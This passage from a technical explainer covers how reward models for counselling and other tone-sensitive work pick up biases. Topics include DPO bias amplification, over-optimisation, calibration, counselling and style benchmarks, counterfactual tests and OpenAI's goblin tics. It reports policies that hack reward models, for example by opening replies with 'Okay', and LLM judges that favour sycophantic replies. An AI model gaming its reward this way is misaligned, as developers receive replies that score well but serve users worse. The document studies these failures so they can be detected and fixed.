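where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). At the start, the policy matches the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of reply B, which an annotator chose, and halves that of reply A. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

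Any bias in the pairs enters the policy through this loss, even though no reward model is involved. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equal, annotators choose the one that opens with "Okay" 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the implicit rewards must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Dividing by a β of 0.1 and exponentiating gives about 58, so a policy that fitted the choices exactly would have 58 times the reference model's odds of opening with "Okay". If the reference model opened 1% of its replies that way, the policy would open about 37% that way.

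In theory, RLHF would reach the same result with the same β and a reward model fitted perfectly to those pairs. Raising β to 0.5 would keep the habit to about 2% of replies, but it would restrain the changes the annotators wanted just as much. Real training usually stops before it fits the choices exactly, so these figures show how the bias grows and are not predictions for a particular run.

### Fixed and regenerated pairs

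Developers can run DPO on pairs collected once, or form new pairs during training from replies generated by the current policy. Fixed pairs take less work and can all be labelled by people, but they may not cover habits that the policy develops later.

Regenerated pairs can include a habit the model has just picked up, but they need quick labelling, usually from a reward model or an LLM judge. Training on them corrects the habit if the scorer rates responses that show it lower, but strengthens it each round if the scorer rates them higher. The steadier results from fresh pairs on PsyCoPref therefore depended on the reward model as well as on the pairs being new.

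A reward model can also become outdated, since its training data contains few replies like those the policy now writes. *POLARIS* (2026) gives this as one reason for using an LLM judge to score long stories. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% older data. For tone, each round of retraining would need new preference labels, which are slow to collect from experts.

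### Over-optimisation

Even with fresh replies, training too long can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Because human labels were too expensive, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, approximately following the formula

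true score = d × (a − b log d)

where *a* and *b* are constants and *d* is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. KL divergence is a measure of drift: how much more probable the policy's replies are under the policy than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for length did not cure the decline and may have made it worse.

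Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule for how much drift a dataset can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true score was roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the drift (KL divergence) and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Drift beyond that logarithm risks over-optimisation. For a dataset of PsyCoPref's size, 34,329 pairs, the logarithm is 10.4. Ten times as many pairs would raise it to 12.7, which supports about 22% more drift and a gain about a tenth larger, leaving aside how well comparisons generalise between prompts.

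In that experiment, the labels came from the same model that defined true quality, so they had no consistent bias. If annotators share a preference for responses that express agreement, training on more of their labels will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

### Over-optimisation in counselling and creative writing

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They tested the policy during training on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, and ran a version of the experiment for creative writing. In both, the reward model's score kept rising after the benchmark score had begun to fall.

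| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The "Okay" habit comes from this experiment. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with that word grew from almost none to about 60%. On MindEval, the score that fell most was the one for natural, non-formulaic replies. Baldo and colleagues had already left out the division by the standard deviation, so that change does not prevent over-optimisation.

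The penalties in the table come from their method, Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model checks 32 recent replies for habits that seem to raise the reward model's scores, and it can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every new reply, and the system subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalised habit that the smaller model finds. The extra checks take compute, and the method can act only after a habit has appeared.

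Two obvious remedies failed. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs in which replies with the discovered habits were labelled worse, and retrained the reward model. The policy then exploited mostly different habits, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell. The same happened when they trained on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, although the reward model could then detect repetition across the policy's replies.

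The evidence has limits because Baldo and colleagues work mainly at Sword Health, which owns the reward model and the counselling data, and because language models graded the benchmarks. The main grader for counselling also wrote the penalties. The pattern was the same with a different grader, Kimi K3: the score fell from 3.85 to 3.54 without penalties and ended at 4.06 with them.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a similar problem in creative writing. The needless explanation or self-praise attached to a piece averaged 417 in length after GRPO with a scalar reward model, compared with 125 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 58 with a generative reward model that compared pairs.

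### Drift penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A drift penalty keeps the policy close to replies that the reward model can judge accurately. Liu and colleagues dropped it for mathematics, where a verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves, but describe it as useful when the reward is a learned model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the penalty did not improve the true score, although they caution that this could depend on their training settings.

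The penalty also doesn't separate useful drift from harmful drift. Raising the share of replies that open with "Okay" from 1% to 60%, and changing nothing else, adds only about 2.1 to the KL divergence. By Gao and colleagues' formula, that is roughly the drift from sampling 20 replies and keeping the best. A limit loose enough for the policy to become warmer would probably allow this habit too.

Early stopping means keeping a version of the policy saved before its quality fell. For the counselling policy trained on the reward model alone, this would have given a MindEval score of 3.69 instead of an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. The policy trained with penalties averaged 3.84 over those steps, so early stopping would have closed two-thirds of the gap between the two policies without any new method. But developers need a measure of quality other than the reward to know when to stop,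 and in tone-sensitive work that measure may be another language model, which has its own biases.

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and treats the result cautiously when their scores differ. Suppose three models score reply A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and reply B at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. A has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.67, but B ranks higher if the developers use each reply's lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The method requires running several models on every reply, and it helps only where the models' errors differ. Three models trained on the same annotators' choices may all give higher scores to "Okay". Baldo and colleagues doubt that any combination of reward models can stay free of exploits on its own.

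## Testing a reward model before and during training

Penalties and ensembles limit the damage from a faulty score, but developers still have to find the fault. They can run some tests before training, with only the reward model and a set of labelled replies, but other tests need replies from the policy as it changes during training.

### Accuracy and calibration

Developers usually start by measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which are preference pairs not used in training. The model is right about a pair if it scores the chosen reply higher. Held-out pairs normally come from the same raters and writers as the training pairs, so a model can score well by learning an incidental pattern in the data, as Echo-N1's scalar model seems to have done with length.

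Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Calibration tests whether that gap is justified. If a calibrated model gives one reply a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that reply about 70% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines two common measures:

- The Brier score is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.
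- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. In each bin it takes the difference between the average prediction and the share of events that happened. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size.

Lower values are better for both. *RewardUQ* (2026) enters each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. If the chosen reply always came first, the label would always be 1, and a reasonable prediction of 0.7 would look too low.

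Suppose three reward models judge the same 100 pairs, and each expresses the same confidence every time.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 70 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Undecided | None (all ties) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The undecided model has a perfect ECE but is useless, so developers should report the Brier score and accuracy as well. Accuracy alone would not separate the first two models. In practice, accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, and their ECE falls from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2% as accuracy rises from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%.

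Good calibration on pairs does not make a single Bradley-Terry score meaningful, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for a separate calibration step before a safety gate relies on such scores. Developers could use replies that people have labelled safe or unsafe for this step. Calibration also does not reveal bias in the labels. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a perfectly calibrated model will give the more agreeable reply a 60% chance of being chosen.

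### What the other tests can miss

An expert agreement test uses fresh expert judgements in place of the existing labels. It can reveal labels that a professional would reject, as PsyCoPref's therapist check was meant to do, but it misses any preference that the experts share. If the sample leaves out close calls, as PsyCoPref's did, the test also misses errors on those.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N replies to one message and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This resembles training more closely than held-out pairs do, because the replies come from one policy and any reply that the reward model overrates is likely to be selected. But it only tests replies that the policy already writes. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, almost no replies opened with "Okay" before training, so best-of-N selection from the untrained policy would probably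 not have revealed the reward model's preference for that word.

Out-of-distribution pairs test a reward model on unfamiliar topics, users or writers. Echo-N1's empathy judge fell from 93% to 69% accuracy when the replies came from another model. These pairs cover only the differences that the developers anticipated, and training may lead the policy to produce replies that differ in other ways.

A counterfactual test changes one feature of a prompt or reply and measures the change in score. If adding "Okay" to the start of a reply raises its score, developers have found a bias directly. However, they can only test features they already suspect, and a rewrite meant to change only the tone can also change the advice.

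People can also compare the trained policy's replies with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which. Only this test measures what the developers want to improve. It is slow, and judges may miss faults they weren't asked to look for. OpenAI had people try its flattering GPT-4o update before launch, but had no test that tracked sycophancy.

### PRMB, a benchmark for counselling

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy in which clients examine their thoughts and try changes in behaviour. They took 118 cases of six sessions each from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. Each test item gives the reward model a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest turns of the conversation.

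The chosen reply is the counsellor's reply in the source case. Ten language models wrote the rejected replies, prompted to make them subtly bad based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients report. These include a therapist who does not listen, a loss of hope, and dissatisfaction with how therapy ended. The benchmark has 6,948 pairs and 6,945 best-of-N items. In each best-of-N item, the reward model must rank the counsellor's reply above four bad ones.

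Three licensed CBT practitioners judged 200 of the pairs and picked the intended reply in 86%, 92% and 94%. Their majority choice matched the label in 96% of pairs, and all three agreed in 84%. It follows that all three preferred the reply written to be bad in about eight pairs. A few labels are therefore probably wrong, but most reflect a difference that practitioners can see.

The table shows some of the results. The generative models in the study are all LLM judges, with no special training as reward models.

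| Model | Type | Pairs | Best-of-N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 86.5% | 67.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 83.7% | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 83.7% | 60.9% | 72.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 73.1% | 45.6% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1% | 40.0% | 52.6% |
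| Random guessing | | 50% | 20% | 35% |

Neither type was clearly better. The best scalar model agreed with the pairwise labels about as often as the strictest practitioner did, although the practitioners saw only a sample. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step without the relevant knowledge lowered its best-of-N accuracy from 62.7% to 57.8%, while giving it retrieved CBT material raised it to 65.8%.

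A reward model that is right on 86.5% of pairs would beat four bad replies only 56% of the time if its errors were independent, and the best scalar model did so 67% of the time. The lower best-of-N scores are therefore not evidence of an additional weakness, although Zhou and colleagues conclude from them that pairs overstate how well reward models work in practice. Best-of-N accuracy is still more useful than pairwise accuracy, because a reward model in training also has to rank several replies at once.

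### How well PRMB predicts dialogue quality

To test whether PRMB predicts performance in use, the researchers had four policies write 16 replies to each of a set of new prompts. Each reward model then selected the replies it scored highest. Reward models that ranked higher on PRMB tended to select better replies, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

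This is weak evidence that PRMB is the better predictor. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, and with so few, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking could account for the whole difference.

The measure of quality is a bigger problem. The researchers compared each pick with the source counsellor's reply using BERTScore, the similarity measure that lowered answer quality when Li and colleagues used it as a reward. They acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. The correlation therefore shows that reward models which prefer the counsellor's replies also pick replies that resemble them. It does not show that clients or practitioners would prefer those picks, or that training on these reward models would improve a policy.

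### Whether the source gives the answer away

In every PRMB item, the chosen reply comes from the source case and the rejected ones come from a prompted model. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising where a reply came from, without judging the counselling. The researchers removed replies with extreme differences in length, but wording, rhythm and punctuation could still reveal the source. The check by practitioners does not rule this out, because they saw the same pairs and may have responded to the same cues.

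The scores suggest that the reward models did more than recognise the source. The six models examined in detail averaged 85.8% accuracy on pairs where the bad reply showed misbehaviour by the therapist and 79.4% where it showed a harmful effect of treatment, such as lost motivation. A model that relied only on the source should do about equally well on both, unless some kinds of bad reply are easier to recognise as machine-written.

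The cue could also lower scores. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a role-play benchmark in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, taking the chosen replies from novels, films and television scripts. Annotators sometimes marked these replies down because they looked less polished than the model-written alternatives. After a language model rewrote the human lines in a comparable style, disagreement among annotators fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. The rewriting may also have improved the lines, so removing the cue may not explain the whole fall. General reward models that learned to score polished text higher may likewise have underrated PRMB's counsellors.

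The risk is greatest for a reward model trained on pairs built in the same way. Because the counsellor's reply wins in every pair, the model could learn to recognise counsellors' phrasing and then reward it during policy training, whatever the advice.

Three checks would measure the problem:

1. Train a simple classifier to identify the counsellor's reply from the two replies alone, without the conversation. If it succeeds far more often than half the time, the replies contain cues that need no understanding of the client.
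2. Have one language model rewrite both replies in the same style, ask practitioners to confirm that the meaning survived, and score the pairs again.
3. Have the same model write both replies, one from the ordinary counselling prompt and one from the prompt that introduces a fault. The researchers' bad replies already start from such an ordinary prompt, so this would be cheap.

If a reward model's accuracy stays high in the last two checks, it can distinguish good counselling from bad. If its accuracy falls to near 50%, the original score came mostly from recognising the source.

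### What general benchmarks show about tone

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. It has no section on tone. In every section except ties, the model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The ties section comes closest to what tone-sensitive work needs. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This test would suit a support assistant, which constantly has several good replies to choose from. But the section has only 102 prompts, none about emotional support. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the rest of the benchmark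 but left this section out because it did not fit the paper's method.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results well across 113 reward models, with a correlation of 0.87. The tasks were mostly mathematics, code, factual questions and exact instructions. Scores predicted the results of PPO training much less well. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built on a different base model from it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the top scorer.

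*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controls for style. GPT-4o wrote most of the good and bad replies, so that a reward model could not use the source to tell them apart. Each reply has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy when the good reply has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the bad reply is more elaborate.

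The top model in 2024 scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. It often preferred a wrong answer that was longer and better formatted. A high score on hard comparisons doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests a bias towards brevity. The gap between the easy and hard scores is therefore a better measure of style bias than the hard score alone. These two-year-old results describe models that developers have since replaced, although *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

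RM-Bench also provides little information about tone. Mathematics and code make up more than half of its prompts. For the chat section, the researchers removed prompts unrelated to factual knowledge, including "How are you feeling today?", and the bad chat replies contain factual errors. But a developer could use the same design and vary warmth instead of formatting. For the student who wants to quit, the hard comparison would set the cold, sound reply C against reply A, which warmly endorses quitting. The easy one would set the warm, sound reply B against a cold reply endorsing quitting. A reward model that gets only the easy comparison right is rewarding warmth over sound advice.

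RoleRMBench, the role-play benchmark, partly tests tone. The seven abilities it covers include keeping to a character's persona and tone, and holding the user's interest with expressive language ("attractiveness"). The best general reward model averaged 70.6%, GPT-4o 69.1% and GPT-5 67.6%, against 50% for guessing. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on role-play rankings reached 88.3%. It had an advantage because its training pairs followed criteria similar to the benchmark's, but the result suggests that a reward model can learn tone for a particular purpose from suitable data.

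The benchmark is small. Most of its percentages are consistent with samples of 50 to 71 pairs per ability, so a score of 70% on one ability has a margin of error of at least about 11 points. The benchmark also includes only pairs in which the chosen reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other, which excludes trade-offs such as a warmer reply with less sound advice. Its measure of attractiveness in role-play includes dramatic tension, which a distressed student may not need.

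Three scalar models appear in the published results of all three benchmarks below.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RoleRMBench | PRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 64.2 | 59.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 65.1 | 76.7 |

These models rank in the reverse order on PRMB from their order on RewardBench 2, where the first of them was the overall leader. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a team can't choose a counselling reward model by its general score.

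### Why 720 contests can amount to six

Large samples can still give a misleading sense of precision. Reappraisal-4B is a small model that suggests less upsetting ways to see a difficult situation. Its developer, idealab-cs2, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Featherless' *reappraisal-4b-grpo-committee* (2026). The results are self-reported and come from a copy of the developer's model card hosted by FriendliAI.

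The developer compared Reappraisal-4B's suggestions with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. Llama-3.1-70B judged 720 contests, and Reappraisal-4B won 87.2%. If the contests were independent, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would be 84.6%.

But all 720 contests used the same six scenarios. If the model happens to handle a quarrel with a friend well, it will tend to win most contests about that quarrel, and a hundred more would add little evidence about how it handles other situations. According to the card, the effective sample size is about six.

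A cluster bootstrap allows for this. It draws six scenarios at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and calculates the win rate over all contests on the scenarios drawn. After thousands of such samples, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. For Reappraisal-4B it runs from 78.1% to 94.8%, more than three times as wide as the naive interval. The whole interval is above 50%, so the win over GPT-4-0314 still holds.

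Even the corrected interval does not show how well Reappraisal-4B will handle new scenarios, because the model was tested on the same six scenarios it had trained on. It beat DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, in 67.3% of contests on those six, but in only about 39% to 45% on new ones. The developer then let Reappraisal-4B write several suggestions and submit the best. The version that did best on one set of new scenarios tied with DeepSeek-R1 there, but won only about 38% of contests on another set reserved for confirmation. The tie was partly luck, since picking the best of several versions on one test tends to pick a lucky result.

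PRMB has a milder form of the clustering problem, with about 59 pairs per case. If all 6,948 pairs were independent, the margin of error on a score of 86.5% would be 0.8 points. If each case counted only once, it would be about six points. The actual margin is somewhere between these, so small gaps in the ranking may not reflect real differences.

### A test sequence for a small team

A team building a counselling assistant could run the following sequence with three practitioners. The sample sizes are rough starting points.

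1. **Split the data by client.** Keep every conversation with one client on the same side of the split. Seal some clients' cases until the end.
2. **Score the held-out pairs.** Report accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, with intervals that resample clients. Read the errors with the largest score gaps, because these are the mistakes the reward model is most confident about.
3. **Ask the practitioners to judge 150 pairs.** Hide the labels and rewrite all replies in one style. Take at least half the pairs from a single policy, so that close calls are included, and use some topics and writers absent from the training data. If the reward model agrees with the practitioners much less than they agree with each other, collect better data.
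4. **Build 50 counterfactual sets.** For each message, write warm and cold versions of sound and unsound advice, and have one practitioner check the set. Make further copies that change only the length, layout or opening words.
5. **Test best-of-16 selection on 100 new messages.** The practitioners compare the reward model's pick with a random reply from the same 16. If they don't prefer the picks, don't start training.
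6. **Train for 200 steps and check every 50.** One practitioner compares 50 replies with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which, and the team reads them for repeated habits. Stop when the reward keeps rising but the practitioner's preference does not.
7. **Open the sealed cases once.** The practitioners compare 100 conversations by the final policy with 100 by the starting policy. If the team changes the policy afterwards, it needs new cases for the next final test.

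This comes to about 1,300 expert judgements. At two minutes each and the $60 an hour that PsyCoPref paid, they would cost about $2,600. Whole conversations take longer to read, so the real cost would be higher.

These tests would still miss several failures. If all three practitioners favour the same counselling style, the tests will reward it even where clients want another. Rare harmful replies are easy to miss, since finding none in 100 independent conversations is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A reply that comforts the student today but leads to a bad decision next month would pass, because no step follows users over time. The tests would also miss a bias against a way of writing that none of the test messages contain, or a habit that appears only after 200 training steps.

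## Habits that earn reward by accident

Unintended habits, such as the counselling policy's opening "Okay", usually develop in three steps. First, some feature tends to appear in the replies labelled as better. The reward model then learns to reward the feature itself. Finally, training makes the policy produce the feature more often, whether or not the reply is good.

Suppose every reply with careful advice in a counselling dataset also ends with a question, as reply B does, and no other reply ends with one. Annotators choose the careful replies 90% of the time. To match them, a Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It fits the labels equally well if it gives all 2.2 points to the advice, all to the question, or 1.1 to each. The labels can't be used to tell which split is right, because the two features always occur together.

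During policy training, careful advice and closing questions do not always appear together. Suppose the policy writes eight replies with equally careful advice, and four end with a question. If the reward model splits credit evenly between the advice and the question, those four score 1.1 points higher, and GRPO reinforces the question. Adding a question is also easier than improving the advice, so the policy is likely to learn it sooner.

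Features in real data overlap only partly, so the reward model has some evidence about which one matters. Researchers can test how well the model learned from that evidence by changing one feature at a time.

### Five features under test

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The paper calls a reply vague if it makes many broad claims without developing any of them.

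Asking a language model to add jargon to a reply may change other things too, such as the grammar or the rhythm. The researchers therefore used a method called RATE, which rewrites each reply twice:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to increase one feature, for example by making it longer.
3. It rewrites the result to reduce that feature again.
4. The reward model scores the two rewrites. The original answer plays no part in the comparison.

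Both replies have been through the rewriter, so its side effects should largely cancel out. The two replies for vagueness still differ in substance, because one rewrite instruction is to give a broad overview and the other is to go deeper on a single point. The paper's appendix has the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure belongs, which is probably a copying error.

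The researchers used 100 questions per feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset scored the replies, and three people judged each pair of replies.

The reward models preferred the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the reply with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They chose the vague reply about 61% of the time. On both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. They chose the structured reply 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this "miscalibration", although it measures disagreement with people rather than the accuracy of the models' probabilities.

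People chose the more sycophantic reply about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three general models prompted as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result is a reason to test an LLM judge for sycophancy before using it in place of a scalar reward model.

Human votes on individual pairs are not very reliable for length and sycophancy. The researchers scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three random votes between two options would average 75%. The raters could also declare a tie, which lowers the average expected from chance, but some of the reward models' apparent errors are probably noise in the human votes. The overall shares, such as 60.1% against 33.7%, are more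 reliable. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for that feature were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was testing.

### How far the labels explain the bias

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one reply in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the choice averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model favoured features that people, on average, mildly disliked.

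The three-step account fits jargon best, since the labels favoured it slightly and the reward models favoured it much more strongly. The account explains length and vagueness less well. In the training sample, annotators' choices on those features followed about the same pattern as people's choices in the experiment, so the reward models' preference has no obvious source in the labels. Length and vagueness may overlap with something else that annotators liked.

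### Training on counterfactual pairs

To try to repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither reply showed the feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected reply and left the chosen reply unchanged. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary pairs for the structure and jargon features.

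The table gives the changes in percentage points. A negative number in the third column means the reward models moved closer to people's choices.

| Feature | Preference for the altered reply | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
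| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically significant. The reward models had favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so training against these features may have overcorrected.

This kind of overcorrection is likely because the feature appears only in rejected replies, which teaches the reward model that it is bad. A team that thought its reward model overrated warmth could make the same mistake by adding warm phrases only to rejected replies. The reward model would learn to penalise "I'm so sorry", which appears in reply B as well as reply A. Adding warmth to the chosen reply in half of the pairs and to the rejected reply in the other half would instead teach it that warmth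 does not decide which reply is better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions in English and did not train a policy on the repaired reward models. Counterfactual pairs can correct a bias that developers already know about, but Baldo and colleagues found that a policy may then exploit other biases.

### What reward models learn by heart

A reward model can judge a pair of replies correctly because it learned something general or because it memorised the answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, distinguished these cases using two collections of users' choices. The replies in PRISM came from 21 language models, while the competing replies in the other collection, which they call Community, came from the same model.

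For each collection, 25 small reward models were trained on overlapping parts of the data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and left out for the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models assign to the right choice, minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 95% and 40%, the score is 0.55.

The researchers labelled each reply with 84 features and estimated how much each group of features influenced accuracy. The table shows the average size of that influence on unseen pairs. It omits facts about the users and how clear-cut their choices were.

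| Feature group | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the reply | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Dialogue acts, such as asking or apologising | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Features related to tone mattered much less than length in PRISM, but emotion mattered almost as much as length in Community. Policy training is more like Community because all the replies in a group come from one policy, so the PRISM results may understate how much emotional wording affects scores during policy training.

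The reward models tended to learn simple rules, such as preferring the longer or more compliant reply, and to memorise the exceptions. For example, a model could memorise that users preferred the shorter reply in a particular training pair. But a policy in training writes new replies, which the reward model hasn't memorised, so it scores them by the rule. "I'm so sorry. Do you want to tell me what happened?" might be a good first reply to an upset student, but a reward model that had learned such a rule would tend to underrate it.

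The reward models did worse on unseen pairs in both collections when only the chosen reply accepted the user's framing without question, as reply A does. This complicates the usual worry about sycophancy, because the models had apparently not learned a general preference for such replies, even though users had chosen them in these pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues used reward models with 1 billion parameters, which were correct on only 63% of PRISM pairs and 69% of Community pairs. A check with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results. To study memorisation, they trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy peaked after one. A developer who stopped at the peak would probably see less memorisation. The influence scores show associations, so they do not prove that a reward model responds to length or emotion itself.

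### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an accidental habit through several generations of deployed models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

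The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the creature mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

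Staff suspected that training was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they examined how each reward signal had scored outputs the model wrote during reinforcement learning, comparing those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

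That percentage is a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. A RATE-style test, with one rewrite that adds the creature and another that removes it, would show whether the word itself earned the extra reward.

Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. Staff found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both settings during training. If the habit doubled from 1% to 2% of Nerdy outputs, for example, it might also double from 0.01% to 0.02% elsewhere. The same network produces both kinds of output, so making a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

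Developers sometimes reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those outputs contain a tic that earned reward, the next model learns the tic and produces more examples of it. The habit can then persist after the original reward is gone. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

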